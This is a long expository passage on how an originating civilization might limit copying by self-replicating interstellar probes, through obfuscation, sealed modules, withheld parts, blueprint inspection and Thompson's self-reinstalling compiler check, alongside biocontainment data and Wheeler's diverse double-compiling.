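Indistinguishability obfuscation is still immature. According to the history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the size of the obfuscated program in one early family of methods grew as the original size to the power 10.92, and later as the fifth power. At those rates, a program of 100 steps would become about 10²² or 10¹⁰ steps long, ignoring constant factors. With newer methods, the size grows much more slowly, in some cases almost in proportion to the original program when there is a short proof that the programs being compared are equivalent. Even so, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) says that indistinguishability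 obfuscation "remains far from practical". *Machina iO*, the development plan of the Ethereum research group PSE, lists obfuscating a program with at least 64 bits of input as a goal for 2026 and rates its roadmap as 10% complete.

An origin's obfuscation would also have to withstand quantum computers. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) report in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the constructions based on well-founded assumptions do not. The alternatives use lattices, as do the signatures that an origin might adopt to resist quantum computers. But Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say that all current lattice-based obfuscation depends on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already shown to be false. A civilization that launches interstellar probes may well have solved these problems, but its probes could still use the list of commands just as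 easily.

### Programs that run only once

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes a way to limit how many times a program can run. A one-time program runs on a single input that the user chooses, and then never works again. The user learns the result for that input and nothing else about the program. The limit can also be set to k runs, so a licence for two copies could be a program that runs twice.

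Software alone can't ensure that it runs only once, since the user could copy it first. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore added a simple device, the one-time memory, which stores two keys. The user sends it a 0 or a 1, and it returns the corresponding key and never releases the other. They tried to assume as little as possible about the device, which leaves much less to protect than an entire processor would. The device still works if any memory it reads leaks immediately, as long as the key it never reads stays secret and nobody can reset the bit that records whether it has been used.

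The program itself is a garbled circuit, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao had invented earlier. For a circuit element that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, the programmer makes two random keys for each input, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1, and encrypts each of the four possible results under the matching pair of keys. A user with the first input's key for 1 and the second input's key for 0 can decrypt only the result for that combination. That result is a key for the next element, so the user can work through the whole circuit, but only for the input whose keys came out of the one-time memories. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum strengthened the method so that it also withstands users who don't follow the instructions.

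In a probe, the licence would be the program's input. A 256-bit licence would require roughly 256 one-time memories. The probe would check the licence against the public key before using it, since a licence garbled in transmission would waste the program's only run. Given a valid licence, the program would produce the construction commands, and no second licence could make it produce them again.

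One-time programs suit electronic cash because a program that issues a coin only once prevents anyone from spending it twice. An origin would like a licence to be equally impossible to reuse. But a coin is valuable because others will accept it only once, whereas a probe can follow a list of construction commands as often as its tools allow. By definition, a one-time program gives the user the full result for one input, which is all a probe needs to get the list.

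Without special memories, a quantum state cannot hold a one-time program that always gives the same answer to the same input, as Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed in 2013. Quantum states seem suitable because nobody can copy an unknown one and reading information out of one usually disturbs it, so running the program might destroy it. Gupte and colleagues explain that if the answer is certain, reading it barely disturbs the state. The user can run the program, note the answer, run the steps backwards to restore the original state, and then try another input.

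The method can work when the answers are sufficiently random, and researchers have used it to make tokens that sign one message and then stop working. An origin could try to use this by having its program choose at random among many variations of the probe. But Gupte and colleagues explain that if part of the answer is the same every time, a user can extract that part and still restore the state. The variations would presumably have much in common, since they all have to be working probes.

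### Programs that nobody can copy

Quantum copy protection instead lets the user run a program as many times as they like but not produce a second working copy. Scott Aaronson proposed it in 2009, and a later version of the work appeared as *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011). Copy protection would prevent a parent probe from copying the sealed-in program for its child, so each new probe would need a fresh quantum state from the origin.

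Copy protection can't work for a program that the user can learn from its outputs. Suppose a program multiplies its input by 3 and adds 5. A pirate who tries it on 0 and 1 gets 5 and 8. If the pirate knows that the outputs lie on a straight line, those two results are enough to write an equivalent program. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes the general form of this attack, in which a pirate runs the protected program, learns the original from the results, and passes it on.

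A blueprint program is an extreme case. It might have only one useful input, the licence, and its output is the list of commands. After one run, the probe has the list and no longer needs the program's quantum state, even if that state cannot be copied.

*Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that copy protection is also impossible for some programs that users can't learn from the programs' outputs. It then proposed a weaker goal, secure software leasing, and gave a provably secure way to achieve it for certain programs. According to *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022), this construction reveals the software completely, but honest users can detect a pirated copy. An origin would gain little from this by itself, because a pirate probe can build from a leaked design without asking any honest user to test it. The scheme would help only if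 other probes looked for pirates.

### Who makes the next sealed module

Even if a sealed module could keep the construction commands secret, each child would need its own module. Suppose the origin encrypts each licence so that only the intended module can open it. That module needs a private key that nothing else can access, because a controller with the key could open the licence and decrypt the blueprint.

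If the parent's tools write the private key into the child's module, the parent knows the key. The new module could avoid this by generating its own key internally and reporting only the matching public key to the origin. But the controller could build an unsealed imitation of the module, report its public key, receive a licence for it, and read everything inside. The origin would receive only the public key by radio, and could not tell from it whether the module was sealed.

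On Earth, a manufacturer solves this problem by vouching for the modules it makes. Research on secure hardware often assumes such a manufacturer. In *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, Goyal, Ishai and colleagues describe one-time programs with an honest sender who supplies the tokens and a receiver who may be malicious. But in a self-replicating probe, the receiver runs the factory that makes the tokens. One-time memories pose the same problem because the child needs a new set and the parent must not learn the keys that go into it.

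The parent's sealed module could certify the child's. To do this reliably, it would need accurate data on how the tools built the new module, but that data comes from sensors that the controller can reach. The controller could send the parent's module readings from the construction of a genuine module while building a fake one. The designers could put the sensors inside the seal, then the chip-making tools, then the equipment that makes those tools. Eventually the seal would enclose the whole factory, which would take in ore and licences and produce probes that each contained another sealed factory.

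This arrangement is consistent, because no outside controller would see any commands and every sealed factory would be built by another, back to the first, which the origin built itself. But the seal would have to enclose something like Freitas's 443-ton seed, much of which mines and refines rock, and withstand captors and natural wear for thousands of years. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum preferred one-time memories partly because engineers can examine a simple device much more thoroughly than a complicated one, and a sealed factory would be extremely complicated. The software inside it would also have to be trustworthy, because it would have access to both the readable blueprint and the tools.

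The origin could avoid the regress by making all the modules at home and shipping them out. The supply of modules would then limit copying.

### Dividing the design among many modules

It might be better to use seals to keep the whole design from being available in any one place. Suppose a probe has a hundred small workshops, each with its own sealed module that holds 1% of the design. One workshop makes motors, another makes lenses, and each delivers only finished parts. Opening one module or tapping one set of wires would reveal only a small part of the blueprint. The modules would also be simpler than a sealed factory, so they would be easier to protect.

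No one seems to have published a plan for dividing a probe's construction like this. The nearest proposal, as reported by Freitas and Merkle, is Silcox's response to the danger he saw in self-inspection. He wanted designers to spread the replication controls over many sites in the machine, so that a daughter machine built without them would not function. He wanted to prevent the controls from being lost, not to hide the plans, but the same layout could do both.

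Someone with a 10% chance of defeating each module would have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of defeating all hundred if the attempts were independent, but they probably would not be. If the modules share a type of seal, a method that opens one is likely to open the rest, and the same controller has access to every workshop. Different probes could also pool what they learn. If each recorded one workshop at random, it would take about 519 probes on average to collect all hundred parts of the design. Ellery's fleet has more than that many after six generations, although the probes would have to cooperate.

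Self-inspection is a greater problem, because the finished child contains every part that the plans describe, even if those plans are divided among a hundred modules. The parent could switch the child off, take it apart and measure the motors, the lenses and everything else without opening a module or recording a command.

The modules could still resist inspection by erasing their contents when someone opens them. The parent would then have a full description of the probe except for the contents of a hundred small casings. An unchecked copy would need something to direct its workshops, but it wouldn't have to use the same modules. If the parent has measured the motor and observed the workshop making several, it can write its own instructions for making motors and run them on an ordinary computer.

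This reconstruction could take a lot of work. Some parts might be too fine for the probe's instruments to measure, and some materials might depend on a process that leaves no trace in the finished product. The origin could hinder reconstruction by giving its probes poor microscopes, but probes that explore planets and repair themselves need good instruments. It could also use controllers too limited to work out a design from measurements. Against such controllers, a divided and sealed blueprint might hold for a very long time, and it would make an accidental unchecked copy less likely. To ignore the licences, a controller would have to carry out a long programme of engineering research, whereas with a plain encrypted blueprint it would only have to keep the decrypted file.

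The modules would be much harder to replace if they did something the parent could neither copy nor do another way. For example, a module might contain a catalyst that every workshop needed and that nobody could make from local materials. The origin could then let the probe read the entire blueprint, because the probe could not build a working workshop without the catalyst.

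## Withholding something the probe cannot make

A licence, a decryption key and a blueprint are all information, so a probe that has received one can keep it and use it again. But each time a probe installs a microchip in a child, it has one fewer left, so if it can't make microchips, it can build only as many children as it has chips.

An origin could attack premise 3, which says that a probe's constructor can build the probe without its verifier, by withholding a part that the probe cannot make. The constructor could still leave the verifier out, but it could not finish any probe, with or without a verifier, unless the origin supplied that part.

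### Instructions and parts from outside

Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to make a replicator depend on its operators, and their design for a molecular assembler uses both. The assembler is a hypothetical machine that would float in a liquid and build objects, including other assemblers, mostly out of carbon and hydrogen. One method is the broadcast architecture, in which the assembler stores no plans. Its operators send pressure pulses through the liquid to drive a piston that supplies both power and commands, so the assembler stops if the pulses stop. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes.

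In the vitamin architecture, operators withhold materials. Humans have to eat vitamin C because their bodies can't make it, and replicator engineers use "vitamin" for any part or substance that a machine needs but can't make. As Freitas and Merkle explain, the assembler's tool tips need 30 atoms of silicon and 30 of tin, which it gets from about a dozen special molecules that the operators add to the liquid. If the operators leave these molecules out, the assembler can still make ordinary hydrocarbon products, but it can't build another assembler.

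Freitas and Merkle call both architectures "inherently safe" because the machine on its own lacks something essential to replication. No separate safeguard has to detect and stop a violation. In their chapter on public safety, they say the two architectures eliminate "almost any possibility" of replication outside a highly artificial setting.

Withholding parts from a probe is more dependable than withholding instructions. The probe could record instructions from a broadcast or a sealed module and play them back, but a recording cannot replace a part the probe has used.

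### A thousand modules

Suppose the first probe leaves home with 1,000 supplied modules, every new probe needs one, and nothing in the field can make a module or do without it. The fleet can then build at most 1,000 probes. In general, the number of copies can't exceed the stock divided by the amount each copy needs. This limit applies equally to licensed probes, unchecked copies and anything a captor builds. A disobedient probe can use up its share of the modules early, but it can't raise the limit.

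The metallurgist Peter Marinko gives almost the same rule in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026). Marinko divides the stock by the number of vitamins per copy and calls the result the number of generations, but it is strictly the number of copies. If the population doubles each generation, 1,000 modules run out during the tenth, because nine doublings use 511 and ten would use 1,023.

A probe could take a module out of an old probe and install it in a new one. The fleet might therefore build more than 1,000 probes over its history, although no more than 1,001 could work at once, counting the first. An unchecked line could also replace the licensed fleet by dismantling it for parts, because the stock of modules limits the number of working probes but does not ensure that they have verifiers.

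Signed licences would still be useful for bookkeeping. They could specify which probe may build at which star, and the origin could use the records to track where its modules went. A probe that ignored its licence could build in the wrong place or at the wrong time. But the stock of modules limits the total number of copies, and that limit would be the same even if anyone could forge the signatures.

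In return, the origin gives up open-ended exponential growth and has to supply something for every probe, not only the first few.

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a design of this kind for exploring the solar system. The 70 kg probe would collect asteroid material with a robotic arm and print its mechanical parts from a metal clay. It could make 47 kg of each copy. The other 23 kg, including the computers, sensors and solar cells, would come from Earth. Borgue and Hein chose this arrangement because today's machines for printing electronics are too heavy and complicated to replicate. They did not intend it as a safeguard, but they note that replication would end when the supplied components ran out.

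An ordinary probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh 25 kg, so each copy saves only 2 kg of launch mass. Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at about 17 copies, although the masses in their table imply about two dozen. The break-even point would fall to seven copies if the probe could make 75% of its mass, and to four if it could make 90%.

For an interstellar fleet, the cost depends mainly on how heavy the supplied part is. Ellery's 24-generation fleet has about 2.8 × 10¹¹ probes:

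| Supplied part per probe | Stock for 1,000 probes | Stock for 2.8 × 10¹¹ probes |
|---|---|---|
| 23 kg | 23 tons | 6.4 billion tons |
| 1 gram | 1 kg | 280,000 tons |
| 1 milligram | 1 gram | 280 tons |

Freitas's probe of 107,000 tons could carry the last of these stocks, and its descendants could multiply exponentially until they had used it up. But a stock large enough for a licensed fleet to fill the galaxy would also let an unchecked fleet fill it. To keep a tight limit, the origin has to send the parts in small batches. At a twentieth of the speed of light, a batch would take 20,000 years to reach a probe 1,000 light-years away, while a licence sent by radio would take 1,000 years.

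### Salt and scarce metals on the Moon

Supplied parts are a more flexible control when the supplier is close. Ellery and Eiben propose two such controls for their lunar machines. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so Earth would ship common salt to the machines and could stop the shipments at any time. A single depot at the lunar south pole would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the machines would mine from asteroid material at a few special sites.

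A machine that had discarded all its software restrictions would still need salt and the scarce metals, and a shortage of either would disable many processes at once. Without salt, the machines would lose transparent glass, silicone plastics, drilling mud, one kind of motor magnet, and the electrolysis that extracts metals from rock. Without the scarce metals, they would lose tool steel, another kind of magnet, and the heated cathodes in their vacuum tubes.

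Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that central depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied, and that the salt control wouldn't work on Mars. Controlling the salt supply also limits the number of copies less exactly than controlling the supply of modules, because their chemical scheme recovers some of the salt for reuse, so one shipment could contribute to more than one machine.

In his 2022 paper, Ellery says that only error correction, of these earlier measures, would apply to an interstellar probe. The salt and metal controls depend on a central supplier, which the probe would leave behind. The probe could carry a stock with it, and the counting rule would still hold, but the origin would have to decide the size of the stock before launch and couldn't cut off the supply later.

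### Microbes that need a synthetic nutrient

Nobody can yet test whether required parts restrain probes better than removable checks do, but biologists have run similar tests on ways to stop engineered microbes from multiplying outside the laboratory. One method is to add a kill switch, a set of genes that kills the cell in the wrong surroundings. It resembles a verifier, because the cell could live without it. Another method is to make the cell need a nutrient that it can't produce, which resembles a supplied part.

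Biologists compare the methods by escape frequency, which *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* defines as the probability that an organism gets past the containment. They usually measure it by counting the mutants that survive among a known number of cells. The US National Institutes of Health set a maximum of one escaped cell in 100 million, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*.

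*An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes bacteria that carried a gene for a toxin and could make the antidote only when they had a certain synthetic amino acid, a type of protein building block. The measured rate of escape from this control was about one cell per 71,000 cell divisions.

Other teams built the synthetic ingredient into proteins that the cell needs. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* describes how Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues redesigned six essential genes of the bacterium *E. coli* so that the resulting proteins needed a synthetic amino acid in their cores. This amino acid differs markedly in size and shape from the natural ones. Rovner and colleagues altered 22 essential proteins so that each needed a synthetic amino acid at an important position. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* says that strains with one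 altered protein escaped less than about once in a million. When the team combined three altered proteins in one strain, escapes became undetectable, according to *Genetic Code Expansion*.

Some newer designs fall between these methods, because the cell makes a natural protein and the added chemical only switches it on or keeps it stable. Hoffmann and Cai (2024), in *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, tagged essential yeast proteins so that they broke down unless the hormone estradiol was present. They tried 775 genes and found three that worked particularly well. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes cells whose essential genes switch on only when theophylline, a drug related to caffeine, is present.

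| Safeguard | Escape frequency |
|---|---|
| Toxin, with an antidote that needs a synthetic amino acid | 1.4 in 100,000 cell divisions |
| Essential genes that theophylline switches on | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| One essential protein that needs a synthetic amino acid | Below about 1 in a million |
| Yeast protein that estradiol stabilizes, improved version | Below 1 in 100 million |
| Dependence on synthetic amino acids, strongest strains | Below 1 in 10 billion |

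The last figure comes from *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains*. It is more than a hundred thousand times better than the toxin's, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different organisms and methods. Much of the improvement comes from using several safeguards at once; with only one altered protein, the advantage over the toxin is much smaller. The yeast result shows that a well-designed switch can also be very hard to escape.

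An experiment from the 1960s suggests why withholding a required input has an advantage over a signature check. Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus, an RNA molecule 4,500 letters long, in a test tube and kept it supplied with the enzyme that copies it. Within 70 generations, strands of only 220 letters had taken over. They had lost the instructions for the virus's coat and for the enzyme because they needed neither set of instructions in the test tube. Freitas and Merkle conclude that it is far easier to lose nonessential components than to evolve new structures. A probe could lose its verifier through one small change, but it would have to gain a new ability before it could make a supplied part itself.

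Withholding a natural nutrient contains a microbe less reliably than withholding a synthetic one, because the microbe may find the natural nutrient in its surroundings. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* notes that a microbe can also get such nutrients from its neighbours. A probe might similarly find a withheld part in a wreck or in another civilization's factory.

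The escape frequencies in these experiments give almost no indication of how long dependence on a supplied part would restrain a capable builder. A bacterium escapes only through a lucky mutation or a chance supply of the nutrient, and the tests usually last days or weeks. A probe with good error correction would have far fewer lucky mutations than a bacterium, but its controller could find out what the missing part does and try to make one, which no bacterium can do.

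### Whether a probe could make everything

A replicator's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and information that it can supply for itself. Freitas and Merkle consider 100% closure plausible and quote an argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, already achieve it. These factories can evidently make more factories, since otherwise we could not explain where the existing ones came from.

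Fitting this capability into one probe is much harder. Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, some of which may need yet another machine. The probe must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. Microchips are usually first on the list of parts to supply rather than make, because making a few ounces of them may take several tons of equipment.

Marinko doubts that anyone has faced up to this problem. In his first essay for Centauri Dreams, he argued that the last few per cent of a probe includes the hardest things to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Even wire insulation is difficult, because on Earth it is nearly always a plastic that depends on a petrochemical industry. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. He attributed an estimate of 90–96% closure to NASA's 1980 study of replicators,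 but Freitas and Merkle trace that range to studies of non-replicating space factories.

One reader replied to Marinko that carbon-rich meteorites are 3–5% organic material, so the ingredients for plastics are common in space. Marinko agreed that carbon was not scarce but said that a probe would still have to concentrate it. Others suggested melting metal in mid-air with magnetic fields to keep it off the furnace lining. Marinko agreed that this could work for melting and casting iron, but not for extracting metal from its oxides, which needs a hot, closed container. A reader from the semiconductor industry thought that a decade or two of research could solve the furnace problem, but neither that reader nor Marinko had a solution for making semiconductors.

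Another reader proposed that a probe start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did. Marinko replied that people had a planet with concentrated ores, water and air. A factory that could copy 99% of itself would still stop when its imported 1% ran out. Others pointed out that living things replicate. Marinko answered that life tolerates enormous error and most offspring are lost, whereas a probe has to build precise parts on a schedule.

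Marinko's objections show how much work remains, but he agrees that physics does not forbid full closure. Ellery is more optimistic and thinks large self-replicating probes are within immediate human capacities. A reader of Marinko's first essay argued that any civilization able to launch such probes would already have solved these problems, perhaps by assembling materials atom by atom.

If Marinko's doubts prove right, every probe will need supplied parts anyway, and the counting rule will apply without the origin having to design for it. Otherwise, the origin will have to deliberately leave out the probe's ability to make some part, and the probe may be able to restore that ability.

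### How long a part stays out of reach

To replace a missing part, a probe only needs something that does the same job. The 1980 NASA study imagined a robot that replicated by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. A robot that understood what a fuse did could use a piece of wire instead, so withholding fuses might not stop it from replicating.

Microchips are harder to replace, but Ellery and Eiben plan to use vacuum tubes instead, which need only a few materials that the Moon can provide. An ordinary computer made of tubes would be enormous, so they would print simpler circuits modelled on networks of nerve cells. A probe without microchips might do the same, with a slower or larger controller. It could also try to develop chip manufacturing. People went from the first transistor to the first commercial microprocessor in less than 25 years, with the support of an industrial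 civilization. A probe would lack that support, but it would have finished chips to study and possibly thousands of years to work.

The origin could instead withhold a scarce element, but the stable elements occur throughout the galaxy, and a substance that is hard to find on one world may be common on the next, as salt is on Mars. An artificial isotope would be harder to obtain, since the probe would need a nuclear reactor or a particle accelerator to make it. Borgue and Hein put the uranium and thorium content of asteroids at no more than a few tenths of a part per million, so even fuel for the reactor would take a lot of mining. Still, a probe that can build starships can probably build a reactor eventually. The isotope would also have to survive the voyage, and half of any stock of plutonium-238, which powers the Voyager spacecraft, decays in 88 years.

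No constructor can feasibly make a valid signature on a new message, however good its tools are, but a motor or a furnace doesn't need one to run. So the origin has to withhold something that the probe physically needs, but a capable enough probe could in principle learn to make anything the origin can make by physical means.

An origin could delay this by sending limited probes. A controller that cannot learn, the kind Ellery and Eiben recommend, might never work out how to make a microchip, and a constructor with few tools might be unable to build the machines needed to make one. Against such probes, the counting rule could hold for as long as the fleet lasts, but the origin would lose much of what Tipler wanted from a universal constructor.

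With more capable probes, the delay ends for the whole fleet at about the same time. The first probe to learn how to make the part can send the method to the others by radio, and they can use it any number of times.

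## A builder that refuses to build unchecked copies

Encrypting the blueprint, sealing it in hardware and withholding parts are all meant to make a probe unable to build an unchecked copy, but a capable enough probe might eventually get around each of them. An origin could instead accept that its probes can build unchecked copies and try to ensure that none ever does. This challenges premise 5, which says that at least one probe will build an unchecked copy. In the simplest version, each probe inspects every blueprint before it starts work and refuses to build any replicator that lacks a verifier.

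### Refusal as an induction

A refusal that works in one generation seems to work in all of them. The argument is a mathematical induction:

1. The first probe is compliant.
2. Every replicator that a compliant probe builds is compliant.
3. Therefore, every probe descended from the first is compliant.

Step 1 is easier to secure because the origin builds the first probe at home and can test it for as long as it likes. Step 2 has to hold at every star, without supervision.

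Whether step 2 is true depends on what "compliant" means. Suppose a compliant probe is one that has a working verifier and builds no replicator without one. Probe 12 could obey this rule and still build a child that has a verifier but doesn't inspect blueprints. The child would need a licence to reproduce, but once it had one, it could build a grandchild with no verifier. Requiring the child to inspect blueprints would protect the grandchildren but not the great-grandchildren, and each further requirement would leave the next generation exposed. The definition therefore has to refer to itself, so that a compliant probe is one that has a working verifier and builds only compliant replicators.

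Exact copying makes this workable without circularity. A probe can compare the child's inspection program with its own, bit by bit, and refuse to build the child if they differ. It doesn't need a description of an inspector that contains a description of another inspector, just as von Neumann's blueprint doesn't need to describe itself. If probes build only exact copies, the induction holds except for accidents and capture by outsiders. It is much harder to defend once a child can differ from its parent.

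### Judging an unfamiliar blueprint

If a probe improved its own designs, as Tipler wanted, its inspector would have to judge blueprints it had never seen. The inspector could easily find a verifier in the parts list, but the verifier might be disconnected, or the child's software might ignore it after a certain date. To rule out both, the inspector would have to predict what the finished machine will do.

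Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well any inspector can do this. It concerns properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will finish. A perfect inspector could do this, so it cannot exist. For any program, someone could write a probe controller that runs the program and, if it finishes, starts copying without a licence. That controller is dangerous exactly when the program finishes, so an inspector that could judge every controller could also tell whether any program finishes.

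A blueprint could exploit this with very little code. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved it or found an exception since it was posed in 1742. A controller might search for an exception and disconnect the verifier if it found one. The inspector would have to settle the conjecture to know whether this controller was safe.

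Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result for viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs with copies of themselves. He described a program that runs a supposedly perfect virus detector on itself, then infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Either classification is wrong. In the same way, a child's controller could contain a copy of its parent's inspector and start unlicensed copying only if the inspector approved the child's blueprint.

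Copying alone does not make a program or a probe illegitimate. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, counts as a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Likewise, an inspector on a probe can't ban everything that reproduces, because licensed probes reproduce too.

These theorems rule out a procedure that is right about every blueprint, but a probe can still refuse to build whatever it can't show to be safe. It could reject the Goldbach controller at once, because no legitimate design needs one. It could also reject Cohen's contradictory machine. That would be a mistake, because the machine does no harm once it is judged unsafe, but the only loss would be one peculiar probe. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms to catch more viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004)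 replaces his question with a weaker task, assessing security risks, which a procedure can do for a large class of program behaviours.

People sometimes draw much stronger conclusions from undecidability. Ellery discusses an argument, from a 2008 paper by Hiroki Sayama, that a self-replicating machine is like an attempt to solve Turing's problem, so replication never stops. Ellery replies that biological extinctions show replication can stop. Turing's result rules out a general method for telling which processes stop, but many of them can still stop.

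A cautious inspector will reject some useful designs along with the dangerous ones. A review of malware research by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists detecting trigger-based behaviour, meaning hidden actions that wait for some condition, as an undecidable problem. A verifier that switches itself off on a certain date is an example of such behaviour. An inspector that has to exclude every such trigger may accept only controllers that are very simple or already known.

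### Approved blueprints and their cost

The easiest designs to judge are those the origin has already examined. The origin could give each probe a signed list of digests, one for each approved blueprint, and the inspector would check whether a proposed blueprint's digest is on the list. This takes seconds, and the theorems don't apply because the inspector doesn't have to predict what any machine will do.

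But the probe then can't adapt its designs. If a moon has stronger gravity than expected and a bracket needs to be a millimetre thicker, the new blueprint has a different digest, so the origin would have to approve it, and the approval would take as long to arrive as a licence sent by radio. The origin could approve a range of thicknesses in advance, but it would have to foresee which dimensions might need to change and check that no permitted combination disabled the verifier. The inspector couldn't simply accept any design equivalent to an approved one either, because Cohen also proved that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a program are equivalent.

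Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, found the same conflict between safety and usefulness in ordinary computers. A system is immune to viruses if nobody can alter its programs and it cannot use information to make decisions. For example, a machine that can only display files can't spread an infection. But Cohen thought virtually any system useful for science or development needs more freedom than this. He left open whether a more flexible set of operations could be equally immune.

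A list of approved products also doesn't control what a probe can assemble from them. The list might include a furnace, a lathe, a drill, a computer and a general-purpose robot arm, all of which a probe needs for repairs and exploration. None of these is a replicator, but together they could form a workshop that builds probes, and the arm could assemble it without submitting a blueprint for the whole. To prevent this, the inspector would have to track each product after it leaves the constructor, or the origin would have to leave the more versatile tools off the list.

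Proposals made in the United States in 2025 and 2026 for 3D printers to refuse firearm files raise similar problems. People buy 3D printers to make new things, so a short list of approved objects would defeat the purpose. The printer or its software would have to recognise forbidden objects instead. In an example from Cohen, a virus scanner blocks any file whose first line is 1234567, the mark of one virus, and an attacker gets past it by changing the mark to 123456. A gun designer could likewise get past a printer's filter by altering a part's outline, splitting it into two pieces or adding plastic to cut off afterwards. A broader filter would catch more of these tricks but also block more harmless objects, such as pipe fittings and toys.

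Some 3D printers can also make many of their own parts. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) discusses one called RepRap, whose developers wanted owners to be able to make another for someone else. An owner of a printer with a firearm filter could print parts for a RepRap, add motors and electronics, and install software without a filter. The original printer's filter would not detect a gun, because the owner would have printed only gears and brackets.

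### A check that reinstalls itself

In the designs considered so far, a child has a verifier because the blueprint lists one. An origin could also design the constructor to install a verifier whether or not the blueprint lists one. A famous piece of computer sabotage shows how such a rule could pass from one generation to the next.

In his Turing Award lecture, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an altered compiler for Unix, the operating system he had helped create. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into executable code, which a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in its own language, so the old version builds the new one, much as a parent probe builds its child. Thompson's method had these steps:

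1. He added code that recognised the source code of the login program. When the compiler translated that program, it inserted a secret password that worked for any account.
2. He added code that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source code once, installed the resulting compiler, and removed the additions from the source code.

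After that, anyone who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. But whenever the installed compiler translated the clean source code, it put both additions back. It did this with a self-reproducing program, like the sentence that prints itself twice. Thompson noted that such a program can carry any amount of extra baggage and reproduce it along with the rest. The baggage corresponds to D, the arbitrary device in von Neumann's replicator.

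In 2023, Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on a simulated 1970s computer. His account, *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), gives the code's length as 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. From the same clean source code, an unaltered compiler produced a new compiler of 10,724 bytes, while the altered one produced a compiler of 12,918 bytes.

An origin could use the same method to protect its limit. Whenever the constructor built another constructor, it would add a verifier and the rule for adding one. The constructor would need its own hidden description of the verifier, separate from the main blueprint. If a probe deleted the verifier from its blueprint, its child would still have one.

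However, the builder can follow the rule only if it recognises when it is building a constructor. Thompson's code looked for particular lines of text and would have inserted nothing if a programmer had rewritten them. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility and notes that an attacker can reduce it by looking for many different signs. Cohen suggested defeating Thompson's compiler by writing a new login program and a new compiler so unlike the originals that the hidden code would not recognise them in the time available. A probe's controller could evade the rule in the same way, by designing an unusual constructor. A rule meant to recognise every possible constructor would again face the limit set by Rice's theorem.

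A self-reinstalling check can also fail by accident. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to obtain the altered compiler. According to Cox, who compared several accounts, the group noticed that the compiler grew every time it compiled itself, because a bug added one byte to a stored string. They eventually stopped the hidden code from copying itself and ended up with a clean compiler. Wheeler had written earlier that nobody ever detected the attack. In 2023 Thompson recalled that the group broke the hidden code without finding out what it was, which fits parts of both accounts. An origin's rule would have to survive many generations of copying and repair, including repairs by controllers with no information about the rule.

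### How an independent compiler removes the hidden code

Wheeler showed how to use a second compiler to detect an attack like Thompson's. For decades, many computer scientists had thought that nobody could detect such an attack, because every tool for examining the compiler might itself be compromised. The idea came from a short message that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it.

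Suppose a probe's controller suspects that its compiler adds hidden code. It has the compiler's source code and a second compiler that someone wrote independently. In the common case where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the test goes like this:

1. The controller compiles the source code with the independent compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler.
2. It compiles the same source code again with the intermediate compiler. This produces a final compiler.
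3. It compares the final compiler with the suspect one, bit by bit.

The intermediate compiler will look quite different from the suspect one, because the independent compiler translates in its own way. But if the source code fully describes the suspect compiler, the two should do the same job. Wheeler compares this to translating a program that adds 2 and 2 with two different compilers. The executable code will differ, but both versions print 4. Here the output is a compiler, so when the intermediate and suspect compilers translate the same source code, their outputs should be identical. If the suspect compiler contains hidden code, it will differ from the final compiler, which has none.

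Wheeler applied the test to four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and an independent compiler that can process the source code and doesn't contain the same hidden code. The independent compiler can be slow and limited, since it only has to translate one program. Wheeler concludes that the tester has the advantage, because an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the tester might use, including any the tester wrote privately.

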